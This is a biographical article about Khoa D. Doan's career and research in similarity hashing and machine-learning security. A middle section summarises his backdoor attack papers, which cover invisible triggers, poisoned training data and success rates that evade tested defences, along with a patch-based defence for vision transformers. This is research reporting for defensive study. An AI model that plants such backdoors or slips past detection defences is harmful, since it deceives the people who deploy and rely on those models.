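# Khoa D. Doan: career and research at Virginia Tech, Baidu Research and VinUniversity

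## Who is Khoa D. Doan, and what was his doctorate about?

Khoa D. Doan (Đoàn Đăng Khoa) is a Vietnamese computer scientist and an assistant professor at VinUniversity in Hanoi. He mainly studies similarity search, which means finding the items in a large collection that most resemble a given item, and the security of machine learning models, especially the backdoors that an attacker can hide in them. He came to research late, after working in industry. He wrote software for government agencies, handled satellite data at NASA and built advertising models before finishing a doctorate at Virginia Tech in 2021. By then he was already working for Baidu Research, the research arm of the Chinese internet company.

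Most of the dates below come from Doan's CV from about mid-2021. The months given for Criteo, a French advertising technology company, come from his homepage from the same period. The degree years match those in his official VinUniversity biography, *Khoa D. Doan, PhD*.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | BS in computer science, minor in mathematics, Webster University, Saint Louis |
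| 2008–2014 | Senior software developer, Aquilent |
| 2010–2012 | Senior Java developer, US Department of Energy |
| 2010–2015 | MS in computer science, University of Maryland, College Park |
| 2012–2014 | Research associate, NASA |
| 2013–2015 | Faculty research associate, University of Maryland |
| 2014–2015 | Consultant data scientist, B3Intelligence |
| 2014–2019 | Senior data scientist, Verve Mobile |
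| 2016–2021 | PhD in computer science, Virginia Tech |
| May 2019–February 2020 | Researcher, Criteo AI Lab, Palo Alto |
| From 2020 | Research scientist, Baidu Research, Seattle |
| By the end of 2022 | Assistant professor, VinUniversity |

Many of these posts overlap, so some were presumably part-time. At NASA he worked on distributed systems for large remote-sensing datasets. At Verve, a mobile advertising firm, he built models that estimated what a campaign had added to an advertiser's results, and others that predicted users' age, gender and home location. He held a fellowship in urban computing from the US National Science Foundation in 2016–2017, and his CV also lists a Criteo Research Award from 2018. The advertising work is relevant to his first hashing paper, which is about an advertiser's problem.

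### Similarity search and backdoors

An exact search for similar items compares the query with everything in the collection, which becomes impractical at millions of items. Hashing speeds up the search by using a function to turn each item into a short string of bits, called a hash code, so that similar items get similar codes. The search then compares only the codes. In learning to hash, a model learns that function from data. The older alternative, locality-sensitive hashing, divides the space of items at random without using the data.

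The closeness of two codes is measured by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. The codes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. A processor can compute this in an instruction or two. Hash codes also save memory. If a neural network describes each of ten million images with 2,048 four-byte numbers, the descriptions take up about 82 gigabytes. As 64-bit hash codes, they take up 80 megabytes, which fits easily in a phone's memory. However, the search results are approximate, and most of the research aims to make them more accurate.

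A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model. The model acts normally until its input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. For example, somebody could paste a small coloured square onto a few hundred photographs of cats in a training set and label them all "dog". A model trained on this set may still recognise ordinary cats but classify any cat with the coloured square as a dog. Altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves is called data poisoning. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who controls the training itself can build one in directly.

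Doan's dissertation is entirely about search, and his backdoor research began at Baidu. Both use generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data.

### Replacing the hand-tuned penalties

Doan's dissertation, *Generative models meet similarity search* (2021), brought together five years of work under Chandan Reddy, a professor of computer science at Virginia Tech who chaired his committee. It is dated 23 September 2021. The other four committee members included Sathiya Keerthi Selvaraj, with whom Doan had worked at the Criteo lab.

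The work starts from a criticism of how earlier methods got good codes. A good set of codes has three properties besides keeping similar items together. Each bit should be 0 for half the items and 1 for the other half (balance). Different bits should carry different information, so that knowing one does not help to guess another. And since a neural network outputs fractions such as 0.6, rounding them to 0 or 1 should lose little information. In *Efficient Implicit Unsupervised Text Hashing using Adversarial Autoencoder*, Doan and Reddy (2020) give an example of why balance alone is not enough. If half of a collection has a code of all zeros and the other half has a code of all ones, every bit is perfectly balanced, but there are only two codes, however many bits they contain, and a search has to go through half the collection.

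The usual remedy was to add a penalty for each property to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = similarity loss + λ₁ × imbalance + λ₂ × correlation + λ₃ × rounding error

The researcher must choose the weights λ, and the only general way to do so is to train the model repeatedly with different values. Five candidate values for each of three weights make 125 combinations, and the best combination for photographs may be wrong for news articles.

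Doan's alternative was to train the model to match a single distribution describing the ideal codes, a row of fair coin flips with one for each bit. Coin flips are always exactly 0 or 1, come out 0 half the time, and are independent of one another. A model whose outputs across the whole collection match this distribution therefore has all three properties without a separate penalty for each. The codes capture similarity because the model is an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an item into a code and a decoder network rebuilds the item from that code, so the code has to retain what distinguishes the item.

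Adversarial training does the matching. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoder's outputs from real coin flips, while the encoder learns to produce outputs that the discriminator cannot tell apart from them. In theory, the process settles when the outputs are distributed exactly like the coin flips.

### Finding customers who resemble other customers

Doan, Yadav and Reddy first applied this to data from Criteo in *Adversarial Factorization Autoencoder for Look-alike Modeling* (2019). In early 2018, Criteo had launched a product that takes an advertiser's list of users, called the seed set, and looks for others who behave like them online. The standard approach trained a separate classifier for every campaign, whereas a single hash function could serve them all. Training separate classifiers takes a lot of resources when there are thousands of campaigns, and it works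 badly when the seed set is small.

The records covered clicks, additions to a basket and purchases, by product category. Most entries for most users were empty, and ordinary autoencoders do poorly on such data, so Doan and his co-authors added a layer that models how pairs of features occur together. To test the method, they randomly split each advertiser's seed set in half, gave the method one half, and had it return as many users as the other half contained. They measured recall, the share of the withheld half that the method found. The test covered six advertisers and, for each, a random fifth of the roughly three million other users in the data.

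| Advertiser | Seed users | Boosted decision trees | Hashing, no discriminator | Hashing, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparel 1 | 18,898 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Electronics 1 | 398 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Home and garden | 34,523 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Electronics 2 | 114 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Pets | 3,544 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Apparel 2 | 75,646 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

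Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, were the strongest existing method for nearly every advertiser. The new method beat them for four advertisers and lost for two. The case with 114 seed users is the most informative, because the classifiers had almost nothing to learn from and nearly failed. Doan and colleagues attribute the two losses to larger amounts of training data. Their own figures do not fit this explanation very well, because the pet advertiser, for whom hashing lost, had about a tenth as many seed users as the home and garden advertiser, for whom it won comfortably. Something else about the customers must have helped boosted trees in the two cases where they won.

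Adding the discriminator improved results for all six. The test was offline and measured only how well a method completes a list that an advertiser has already drawn up, so it doesn't show whether the method increases sales. Criteo supplied the data, employed one of the authors and contributed funding through a faculty research award.

### Text, and the end of the game between networks

In adversarial training, two networks train against each other, the encoder's loss goes up and down, and it is hard to know when to stop. In their 2020 study of text, Doan and Reddy dropped the discriminator and measured the mismatch directly with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that values must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

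To compute it, they took a batch of 500 encoder outputs and 500 rows of coin flips and solved for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Training then nudged each output towards its partner, and the loss now fell steadily. They also changed the network's input from the weighted word counts used by earlier methods to the actual sequence of words. During training they deleted words at random so that the codes would tolerate missing text.

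They tested on 18,821 newsgroup posts, 12,902 Reuters news stories and 630,000 encyclopedia entries from DBpedia, counting a retrieved document as correct if it shared the query's topic. With the better of their two sequence-reading versions, 59% of the first hundred results were correct on newsgroups, 83% on Reuters and 54% on DBpedia, compared with 54%, 80% and 51% for NASH, the leading rival method. NASH did better only in the first ten results on Reuters, by less than a percentage point.

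The study separates the effects of the two changes by including a version that matches coin flips but takes word counts as input, as NASH does. This version performed about as well as NASH, slightly better on DBpedia and worse on several of the other measures. It was clearly better than a similar autoencoder without matching, scoring 56% against 49% for the first ten newsgroup results. The matching therefore seems to have brought a plain autoencoder up to the level of the best existing method, and using real sentences as input seems to have moved it beyond that level.

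### The component-wise Wasserstein distance

Pairing whole codes becomes less reliable as the codes get longer, because the number of samples needed for a good estimate of the distance rises exponentially with the number of bits. There are over four billion possible 32-bit codes, and a batch might hold 128. Even a perfect encoder's outputs would have no close match among 128 random targets, so the measured distance is mostly noise.

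A known way around this is to project everything onto a line, where computing the Wasserstein distance requires only sorting, and to average over many lines in random directions. But most random directions are uninformative, and one earlier image-generation system needed 10,000 of them for a batch of 64. Doan, Badirli and colleagues (2020), in *Image Hashing by Minimizing Discrete Component-wise Wasserstein Distance*, noticed that hashing is a special case because its targets are all zeros and ones. The targets therefore sit at the corners of a cube, and the directions that best separate the outputs from the corners are the cube's axes, one for each bit.

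1. The encoder turns a batch of N images into N rows of m numbers between 0 and 1, where m is the length of the code.
2. A random generator draws N target rows of m zeros and ones.
3. For the first bit position, sort the N outputs, sort the N targets, and pair them off by rank.
4. Average the gaps within the pairs. Do the same for every other position and average the m results.

In a batch of four, the sorted outputs for one bit position might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the sorted targets 0, 0, 1 and 1. The gaps are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.2. Training would push the first two outputs down and the last two up, and 0.6 would have the furthest to move. The published formula adds the gaps within a position instead of averaging them, which only changes the scale. Doan and his co-authors alternated five steps of training on reconstruction with one step on this distance.

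The computation needed to pair whole codes grows with N to the power 2.5, where N is the batch size. The new calculation grows only with N times m, where m is the number of bits in each code. Ignoring a similar logarithmic factor in both, a batch of 128 codes of 64 bits each takes roughly 185,000 units of work the first way and 8,000 the second.

However, the paper's theorem that the measure is a valid distance between distributions is too strong. In the bad code, where half the items are all zeros and half all ones, each position taken alone is indistinguishable from coin flips, so the component-wise distance is zero. The measure enforces balance and clean rounding but does not stop bits from repeating one another. The decoder rules out the bad code, because it could never rebuild thousands of different images from two codes. The method therefore depends on reconstruction more than the theory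 suggests, and the case for it has to rest on the experiments.

Doan and colleagues compared the method with eight others on four image collections. It had the highest precision among the first thousand results on all four, at both 32 and 64 bits. With 64-bit codes, its precision on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the version that pairs whole codes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was 0.27, compared with 0.26 for the next-best method.

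The scores on the other two collections were very low. On 25,000 photographs from Flickr, the method scored 0.034 and the next best scored 0.030, but the highest possible score was about 0.08 because each query had only about 80 correct answers on average. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the method scored 0.026 out of a possible 0.5. This was about ten times better than chance and over a third better than the next best method, but about 97 of every 100 results were still wrong. These methods had no labels to learn from. Doan developed the approach further at Baidu in *One Loss for Quantization* (2022).

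### Labels, damaged images and graphs

For data with some labels, the dissertation uses a different method, which Doan, Badirli and Reddy published in 2022 in *Unified Energy-based Generative Network for Supervised Image Hashing*. They trained one network to produce an image's hash code, predict its label, and assign an "energy" to each pairing of image and label, with low energy for plausible pairings and high energy for implausible ones. The system can generate new images of a chosen class by starting from noise and moving step by step towards lower energy. For each real image, it generates one synthetic image from the same class and one from another class, and training moves the real image's hash code closer to that of the first and further from that of the second.

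On CIFAR-10 with 48-bit codes, this raised mean average precision, which rewards ranking correct results early, from 0.735 for the best rival to 0.778. The gain in robustness is more interesting. When Doan and his co-authors corrupted a fifth of the images with speckled noise, their score fell from 0.68 to 0.65, while the same rival's fell from 0.61 to 0.28. The network can repair a damaged image by moving it towards lower energy before hashing it. However, the loss again has hand-set weights, one for rounding error and two to balance the three jobs, so "heuristic-free" in the dissertation's subtitle describes the earlier, label-free methods better than this one.

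The last part of the dissertation concerns graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. A chemist searching for similar proteins wants to know why two of them count as similar. Doan represents each graph as a set of vectors, one for every node, and looks for the best alignment between the nodes of the two graphs, which is the same pairing problem as in the text study. How closely the aligned nodes match determines the similarity score, and the alignment shows which parts of the two graphs correspond.

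Outside the dissertation, Doan co-wrote *Gradient Boosting Neural Networks* (2020) with Selvaraj and four others. Gradient boosting builds a strong predictor by adding simple models one at a time, each trained to correct the remaining errors. The simple models are usually decision trees, but the paper's system, GrowNet, uses shallow neural networks that together form a deep one. It handles classification, regression and ranking. Doan has continued to work with Reddy since the doctorate, and Doan's current homepage lists a 2025 benchmark for scientific equation discovery that the two wrote with four others.

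## What did he do at Baidu Research?

At Baidu Research, Doan worked in the Cognitive Computing Lab in Bellevue, Washington. He was the first author of six papers from this work: three on backdoor attacks, one on a defence and two on hashing. Ping Li was the last author of all six, the position usually given to the senior researcher.

Yingjie Lao worked on all four security papers. He had already co-written a 2019 paper on hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip. Weijie Zhao co-wrote one of the attack papers and the later hashing paper, and Peng Yang co-wrote the defence paper and the earlier hashing paper. In 2022, Lao, Zhao, Yang and Li also published DeepAuth, a method that embeds a fragile signature in a neural network so that its owner can authenticate it. It is not clear where the four work now, but ML Anthology's list of Doan's papers, *Doan, Khoa D*, includes a 2025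 workshop paper on watermarking with Li, Zhao and Lao.

Doan started at Baidu Research in 2020, according to his CV. No source gives a leaving date, but he probably left in late 2022, after two to three years. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) still listed his Baidu affiliation in October 2022, and he was at VinUniversity by the end of that year. He could have left Baidu slightly earlier, because authors often list the affiliation they had when they did the work.

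### Three attacks

The attack papers use the same four image collections: the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and TinyImageNet, which has 200 kinds of object. In all of them, the attacker is assumed to control the training and then hand the finished model to a victim. The main measure is the attack success rate, which is how often the model classifies an image with a trigger as the attacker wants.

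In *LIRA* (2021), Doan, Lao and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could work reliably with a trigger that people cannot see. Their attack succeeded 100% of the time on all four datasets when it targeted a single label, and the defences they tried did not stop it.

Doan, Lao and Li asked in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (2021) whether a backdoor could also escape defences that look for traces inside the model. Their attack, Wasserstein Backdoor, succeeded at least 99% of the time with a single target label, and again the defences they tried did not stop it.

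In the Marksman paper, Doan and colleagues asked whether an attacker could choose which wrong label a model gives at the moment of use, instead of fixing it in advance. With a tenth of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded between 99.7% and 100% of the time on the four collections, and none of the four defences they tried stopped it.

Security researchers publish attacks so that defenders know what they face and can test their methods on strong attacks. A defence that has been tested only on weak ones may give false confidence. Both *LIRA* and *Marksman Backdoor* end by looking ahead to research on defences. The objection is that attackers can use a published attack at once, while a defence may take years or may never come. This objection has some force here, because Doan's homepage links to code for all three attacks. The case for publishing depends on defences following, and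 Doan worked on a defence himself at Baidu.

### A defence for vision transformers

Most image models were once convolutional networks, which start with small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine them step by step into larger shapes. A vision transformer, whose design comes from language models, cuts an image into a grid of square patches and processes them like the words of a sentence. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model adds a code for each patch's position, and each patch can then draw on information from all the others, however far apart they are.

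In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) first tested whether the design of vision transformers offers any protection against backdoor attacks. They took models already trained on a large general image collection and trained them further on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, with triggers in fewer than a tenth of the images. The standard vision transformer gave the attacker's label to 96–98% of images with a small square in the corner and to over 99% of images with a slight warp. Convolutional networks were about as vulnerable.

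The researchers then altered the images before the model processed them, either by removing some patches at random (PatchDrop) or by putting the patches in a random order (PatchShuffle). These patches can be a different size from the model's own. The effect differed between clean images and images with a trigger, and the difference depended on the kind of trigger.

Dropping patches from an image exposes a local trigger, such as a square in the corner. A vision transformer can often recognise a cat from half a photograph because the evidence is spread over many patches, whereas a local trigger is all in one place. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, accuracy on clean images fell only slightly even when almost half of the image was missing, but the attack success rate fell sharply after a small part was removed. If the model's answer keeps changing as patches are dropped, that answer may well have depended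 on a trigger.

Dropping patches works much less well against a trigger that is blended into the whole image, such as a faint reflection, because the remaining patches still contain parts of it. Shuffling the patches works better. It changes the model's answers for clean images a lot, since a cat cut into scrambled pieces, for example, is hard to recognise. With a blended trigger, the model mostly keeps giving the attacker's label, and this stability looks suspicious. Doan and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that the model has learned to recognise the trigger wherever its parts appear.

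The two reactions lead to a test:

1. Take a set of clean images, fewer than 1,000 in these experiments. Disturb each image many times in both ways and count how often the model's label changes.
2. Set a limit for each count. About 90% of clean images should stay at or below the limit for dropping, and about 90% should stay at or above the limit for shuffling.
3. Disturb each new image in the same ways. Flag it if its label changes too often under dropping or too rarely under shuffling.

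Suppose there are 20 trials of each kind, and an image passes if its label changes at most 2 times under dropping and at least 12 times under shuffling. An ordinary cat image whose label changes once under dropping and 16 times under shuffling passes. The label of a cat image with a coloured square might change 7 times under dropping, and that of one with a faint reflection only 3 times under shuffling, so the test flags both. The defender does not need to know which kind of trigger to expect, but in this example the model has to run 41 times for each image instead of once.

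The results for the standard vision transformer were as follows.

| Images | Trigger | Images with a trigger caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small square | 90% | 0.5% |
| GTSRB | Small square | 95% | 1.2% |
| TinyImageNet | Small square | 96% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Reflection | 90% | 17% |
| GTSRB | Reflection | 84% | 4.4% |
| TinyImageNet | Reflection | 91% | 12% |

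The test catches most triggers, but its false alarms matter because triggers are presumably rare in practice. If 10 of 10,000 traffic-sign images carried the small square, the test would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 120 clean images. At the TinyImageNet false-alarm rate, it would flag about 3,500 clean images.

Doan and colleagues write that the test wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images with vision transformers, but they report 35% for TinyImageNet. That figure is also higher than expected from how they set the two limits. Each limit should flag at most about 10% of clean images, so together they should flag no more than about 20%. Doan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

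The test's performance depends on the model's design, as they argue. On TinyImageNet with the reflection trigger, it caught 91% of triggers for the vision transformer but only 12% for ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network. With the small square, it caught most triggers for ResNet18 too, but it flagged over 10% of clean images in every collection.

The same test can clean a training set. Here the defender receives data that may be poisoned and has no clean images for setting limits. The defender trains a model for 50 passes through the data, uses the strictest possible limits to find suspicious images, removes them and trains again. For the vision transformer and local triggers, this cut the attack success rate from over 96% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% on the other two collections. Accuracy on clean images changed by about 1% at most. ResNet18 lost between 2% and 6% of its accuracy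 because the test removed too many good training images. This result is more convincing than the one for single images, since a defender can tolerate losing some clean training images.

The defence covers both local and blended triggers, but the evidence is stronger for local ones. The main detection results use one trigger of each kind, and the results for cleaning a training set use only a local one. Both triggers come from other researchers' attacks, so these results don't show whether the defence would stop *LIRA*, Wasserstein Backdoor or Marksman. They also don't include an attacker who knows about the test and designs a trigger to pass it.

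Doan and his co-authors first submitted the paper in November 2021, made it public in June 2022 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2023. *PASTA* (2026), which presents a new backdoor attack on vision transformers, cites it, though the citation does not show how well the defence has held up.

### What carried over from the doctorate

The Wasserstein distance is the clearest link between Doan's doctorate and his work at Baidu. In his earlier paper on image hashing, Doan compared distributions along one direction for each bit instead of thousands of random ones. In the Wasserstein Backdoor study, Doan and colleagues cite an early version of that paper and again replace random directions with a small fixed set, which they found gave steadier estimates with much less computation.

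*One Loss for Quantization* (2022) applies the idea to images with labels. Methods for learning hash codes from labels already existed, but each came with its own penalties for unbalanced bits and rounding errors. Doan, Yang and Li replaced the penalties with a single one:

total loss = similarity loss + λ × D

D = √((W₁² + W₂² + … + Wₘ²) / m)

Here m is the number of bits, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs for the first bit and a set of fair coin flips. Squaring the distances makes the bits furthest from fair coin flips count more. The researcher has only one weight to choose, λ, and can add D to almost any existing method.

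They tried it on 54 combinations of six methods, three image collections and three code lengths (16, 32 and 64 bits), and mean average precision rose in every one. Most of the gains were small, often between 1% and 2%, but a few were large. With 16-bit codes on CIFAR-10, HashNet rose from 0.69 to 0.79 and DBDH from 0.77 to 0.85. Four of 24 scores fell, by up to 1.7%, when they used an older network, AlexNet, and measured precision among the first thousand results instead.

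Random directions gave similar and sometimes better accuracy, but training took longer. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 24.2 seconds with random directions, 19.4 with the original penalties and 17.1 with one direction per bit.

*One Loss for Quantization* repeats the claim that the measure is a valid distance between distributions, although it still cannot detect bits that repeat one another. This limitation may be useful when the images have labels. Suppose a collection has ten classes and each class has its own code. The codes can be perfectly balanced, with D equal to zero, if every bit is 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five. The looser measure therefore encourages balance without conflicting with the labels. Matching the coin flips completely would spread the images over all possible codes, so images from the same class would need different codes.

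*A Probabilistic Code Balance Constraint with Compactness and Informativeness Enhancement* (2022), from a different group, also uses a Wasserstein term to push hash codes towards a uniform distribution.

### Separate hash functions for users and items

The last of the six papers is again about a commercial problem. A recommender system may use a neural network to score how well an item suits a user, but scoring every item for every user takes too long. Searching a graph of related items reduces the number to score, but the network still has to run several times for each search. Locality-sensitive hashing is fast but works only with certain simple measures of similarity, not with a neural network's scores.

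Doan, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetric Hashing for Fast Ranking via Neural Network Measures*, trained two hash functions, one for users and one for items, so that the inner product of a user's code and an item's code reproduces the network's score. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the inner product is calculated by multiplying the two codes position by position and adding up the results. For example, two 8-bit codes that differ in two positions have an inner product of 6 − 2 = 4. The inner product equals the number of bits minus twice the Hamming distance, so the items with the highest inner products are those with the smallest Hamming distances. The slow network is needed for training but not for finding candidates.

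One reason to use two functions is that users and items are different kinds of object. Neyshabur, Yadollahpour and colleagues also showed that two functions can give shorter and more accurate codes than one, even when both objects are of the same kind, in *The Power of Asymmetry in Binary Hashing* (2013).

Training is difficult because there are so many user-item pairs. A shop with 100,000 users and 50,000 items has five billion, and running the network on all of them would require the computation the method is meant to avoid. Doan and colleagues therefore train on a sample of pairs that includes both relevant and contrasting items. They compared the method with existing fast-ranking methods on several scoring functions and datasets.

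According to his homepage, Doan and his colleagues submitted this paper to nine venues, starting with the SIGIR conference on information retrieval in 2021 and ending with SIGIR 2023, which accepted it. Doan had left Baidu by then, and VinUniversity counts the paper among its own research.

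## What has he built at VinUniversity?

VinUniversity is a private, not-for-profit university in Hanoi. Vingroup, the largest private conglomerate in Vietnam, founded it in 2019, according to TechNode Global, and the two remain close. Vingroup offered jobs to more than 370 people after a three-month AI course at the university, as Quý Hiên reported in *Hơn 370 nhân tài AI thực chiến được Vingroup mời làm việc* (2026). The university planned to train about 5,000 people in 2026. Doan works in the computer science programme of its College of Engineering and Computer Science.

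He probably joined in the second half of 2022. He was still an assistant professor in June 2026, according to *Đoàn Đăng Khoa*, his entry in VinUniversity's research portal. The entry is headed "Professor", but this seems to be a general label, because the biography under it gives the lower rank.

Doan is also associate director of the VinUni-Illinois Smart Health Center, which VinUniversity and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign set up in 2021 to work on medical sensors, health data and remote care. Its opening was announced in July 2022, with $13.5 million from Vingroup, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Vietnam & US partner to open Smart Health Center* (2022). The director is Minh Do, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Illinois. Illinois faculty have been very important to Doan's work since 2022. They advise junior researchers with him and are partners in two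 of his three main applied projects.

In February 2024 he held a third post as director of the Environment Monitoring Lab at VinUniversity's Center for Environmental Intelligence, according to a talk notice from AVITECH, an institute at Vietnam National University, Hanoi. He may no longer hold it, since his homepage in 2026 listed only the professorship and the Smart Health Center under his name, though it still described his research group as a member of the Center for Environmental Intelligence.

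### MAIL Research

The stated aim of Doan's group, MAIL Research, is to develop "Machine Learning Algorithms that Make Sense" for large or constrained applications in advertising, healthcare and sustainability, in which he includes satellite data and farming. He explained this aim in the February 2024 talk by saying that many algorithms get the best scores in controlled research settings but ignore efficiency and other practical limits, so in some fields the methods researchers study have diverged from those people use.

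Hashing fits this aim well because it is designed to save time and memory. Research on backdoors is less closely related. VinUniversity says he aims to improve the training and inference (running the trained model) of existing models, make their assumptions more realistic, and improve the understanding of their security.

People who want to join the group fill in a form on Doan's website. He also offered places for PhD students and research assistants at the end of the 2024 talk. He was to advise them with Heng Ji, a computer scientist at Illinois who works on extracting information from text, and others from her university. In 2026 he was looking for one or two postdoctoral researchers to work on safe and secure machine learning and on language technology for mental health. He would advise them with either Nitesh Chawla of the University of Notre Dame or with both Ji and her Illinois colleague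 Dilek Hakkani-Tür. The same advertisement was on the site in February and May, so the posts may have been hard to fill.

The website also links to a sister group, SAIL Research, and credits most of the listed work to members of the two groups. It does not explain how the groups divide the work. Ten papers on Doan's list have code in MAIL's online repository. Only one has code in SAIL's, and its last author is Kok-Seng Wong, a colleague at VinUniversity, so SAIL is probably Wong's group.

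### Students and assistants

CVMAIL Lab (2026), a computer vision and medical AI group at VinUniversity that is separate from Doan's despite the similar name, reports that the university's first PhD student joined the lab in autumn 2025. Until then, Doan's group presumably relied on research assistants and undergraduates, for whom a doctorate abroad is an obvious next step.

In July 2025, Doan congratulated five members of MAIL on graduate school places:

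- Chau H. Tran, Nguyen K. Hoang and Tuan M. Nguyen at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign
- Hieu N. Nguyen at Pennsylvania State University
- Quan H. Do at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris

Hieu N. Nguyen, who publishes as Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen, has since led a paper with Doan from his new university. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) study why language models trained to reason can lose some of the variety in their solutions. Doan and Rui Zhang of Penn State jointly advised the work, and Chandan Reddy, Doan's doctoral adviser, is a co-author.

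Several others have led papers with Doan as the last author, and most of them are probably members too. Quang H. Nguyen is first author on four papers on Doan's list, more than anyone except Doan. Cao-Duy Hoang led two, and Nghia D. Nguyen, Hoang V. Pham and Phuc M. Nguyen led one each. All nine papers have code in MAIL's repository. Phuc M. Nguyen gave VinUniversity as his affiliation in May 2026.

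At VinUniversity Doan is usually the last author, as Ping Li was on the Baidu papers.

### Regular collaborators

Wong is Doan's most frequent new collaborator, with six papers on the list. Two are about backdoors in federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sharing their data.

Anh Tran co-authored four papers, all on backdoors. His work appears in the 2024 paper list of VinAI, an AI research company that Vingroup also founded. The list includes a paper on defending image classifiers by Doan, Wong, VinAI's Tung Pham and Yingjie Lao, Doan's colleague from the Baidu period.

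Viet Anh Nguyen, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has worked with Doan on recommendation for new users and on continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones. He is also a partner in the chatbot project described below.

Doan has also kept working with earlier collaborators. Lao, Li and Weijie Zhao co-wrote a 2026 paper with him on watermarks in generated text, with Cao-Duy Hoang as first author.

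### Publishing the rejections

Academics usually list only the venue that accepted a paper. Doan's website also lists where he and his co-authors had tried before. He writes that he hopes his "rejection/failure histories" will encourage others to try again. These are the papers that took four or more submissions:

| Subject | Submissions | Year of first venue | Year of final venue |
|---|---|---|---|
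| Hashing for fast ranking | 9 | 2021 | 2023 |
| Continual learning | 6 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Watermarks in generated text | 5 | 2024 | 2026 |
| How image generators represent concepts | 4 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Choosing which images to poison | 4 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Recommendation for new users | 4 | 2023 | 2024 |

Doan says his record is ten rejections, more than even the hashing paper from Baidu can have had. The record must therefore belong to a paper whose history the list doesn't give, perhaps one that no venue has accepted yet.

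The site gives submission histories for 21 papers, which took 58 submissions in total, or nearly three each. Only eight were accepted at the first attempt, including all three papers on backdoor attacks from Baidu. The paper on defending vision transformers needed three attempts. The true average is probably higher, because a list of selected publications leaves out papers that were never accepted. A rejection doesn't have to mean that a paper was poor, since one of the 58 submissions ended because the authors had left out the title.

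Doan has also accepted invitations to be an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, at five major machine learning conferences in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 he announced that he would join the editorial board of *ACM AI Letters*.

He also occasionally holds open office hours, online group sessions that anyone can sign up for, including people outside VinUniversity. He offers advice on research, work in industry and studying in the United States, and encourages people to speak English. He writes that he often felt lost as a student and did not know where to find help. He modelled the sessions on ML Collective, a volunteer organisation that supports people doing research outside the usual institutions. He doesn't say how many people have attended.

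### Farm2Vet

Farm2Vet, the largest of the applied projects, aims to reduce antibiotic use on small farms. Heavy use lets resistant bacteria spread, and some of them infect people. In Vietnam, 89% of livestock farmers run small family farms, according to MIT Solve's *Farm2Vet*, the team's winning application for the prize. Vets are scarce, slow to arrive and expensive in remote villages, so farmers try antibiotics first. Many are also afraid to report sick animals, which makes outbreaks hard to track.

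The proposed platform includes a chatbot that draws on a database of veterinary knowledge to suggest what is wrong with an animal and how to treat it. The platform also connects farmers with vets when they need one. It combines the data from these exchanges to warn the authorities about outbreaks and places where resistance is growing.

VinUniversity and the University of Illinois run the project with two other Vietnamese partners, the Institute of Regional Sustainable Development and the Vietnam National University of Agriculture. Accounts of who leads the project tend to vary with where they were published. *Illinois team awarded £1M for new technologies to help combat antimicrobial resistance*, from IGB, an institute at Illinois, credits a team from that university, while *Farm2Vet wins £1 million Grand Prize*, a Vietnamese report from Bizhub, credits VinUniversity lecturers.

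The prize application names two leads, Giang Phi of VinUniversity's business college and Helen Nguyen, an environmental engineer at Illinois. Nguyen accepted the prize as team lead. TechNode Global calls Doan "another team leader" and notes that neither he nor Phi has a background in agriculture or microbiology. He presumably leads the computing work, though none of these accounts describes his role in detail.

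The funding came from two awards. In June 2024 the team won the £1 million grand prize of the Trinity Challenge, a British charity that funds data projects on global health threats (The Trinity Challenge, *New technologies to help farmers and health workers combat AMR are awarded*, 2024). There were 285 applications from 57 countries. Amazon then gave $337,914 in credits through a health equity programme. Doan dates this award to October 2024, but the university didn't announce it until June 2025 (VinUniversity, *Farm2Vet Receives AWS Sponsorship to Drive Global Health Innovation*, 2025). The team can spend the credits only on Amazon's cloud services, not on vets or field staff.

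The application set out a three-year plan. In the first year, the team would build the platform with farmers and vets around Hanoi, and in the second it would launch a pilot in the rest of the country. The team planned to go region by region because the chatbot has to understand very different dialects. In the third year, it would find many more users and test ways to pay for the service.

By June 2026, after 18 months of work, the team had built the platform and expanded its field tests from 30 to about 100 users, according to The Trinity Challenge's *Eighteen Months In* (2026). It had also formed a company, Farm2Vet LLC, to keep the service going after the prize money runs out. The nationwide pilot should have been under way by then, according to the original timetable. Testing with about 100 users is enough to find faults in a chatbot, but that is far too few people to affect antibiotic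 use in Vietnam.

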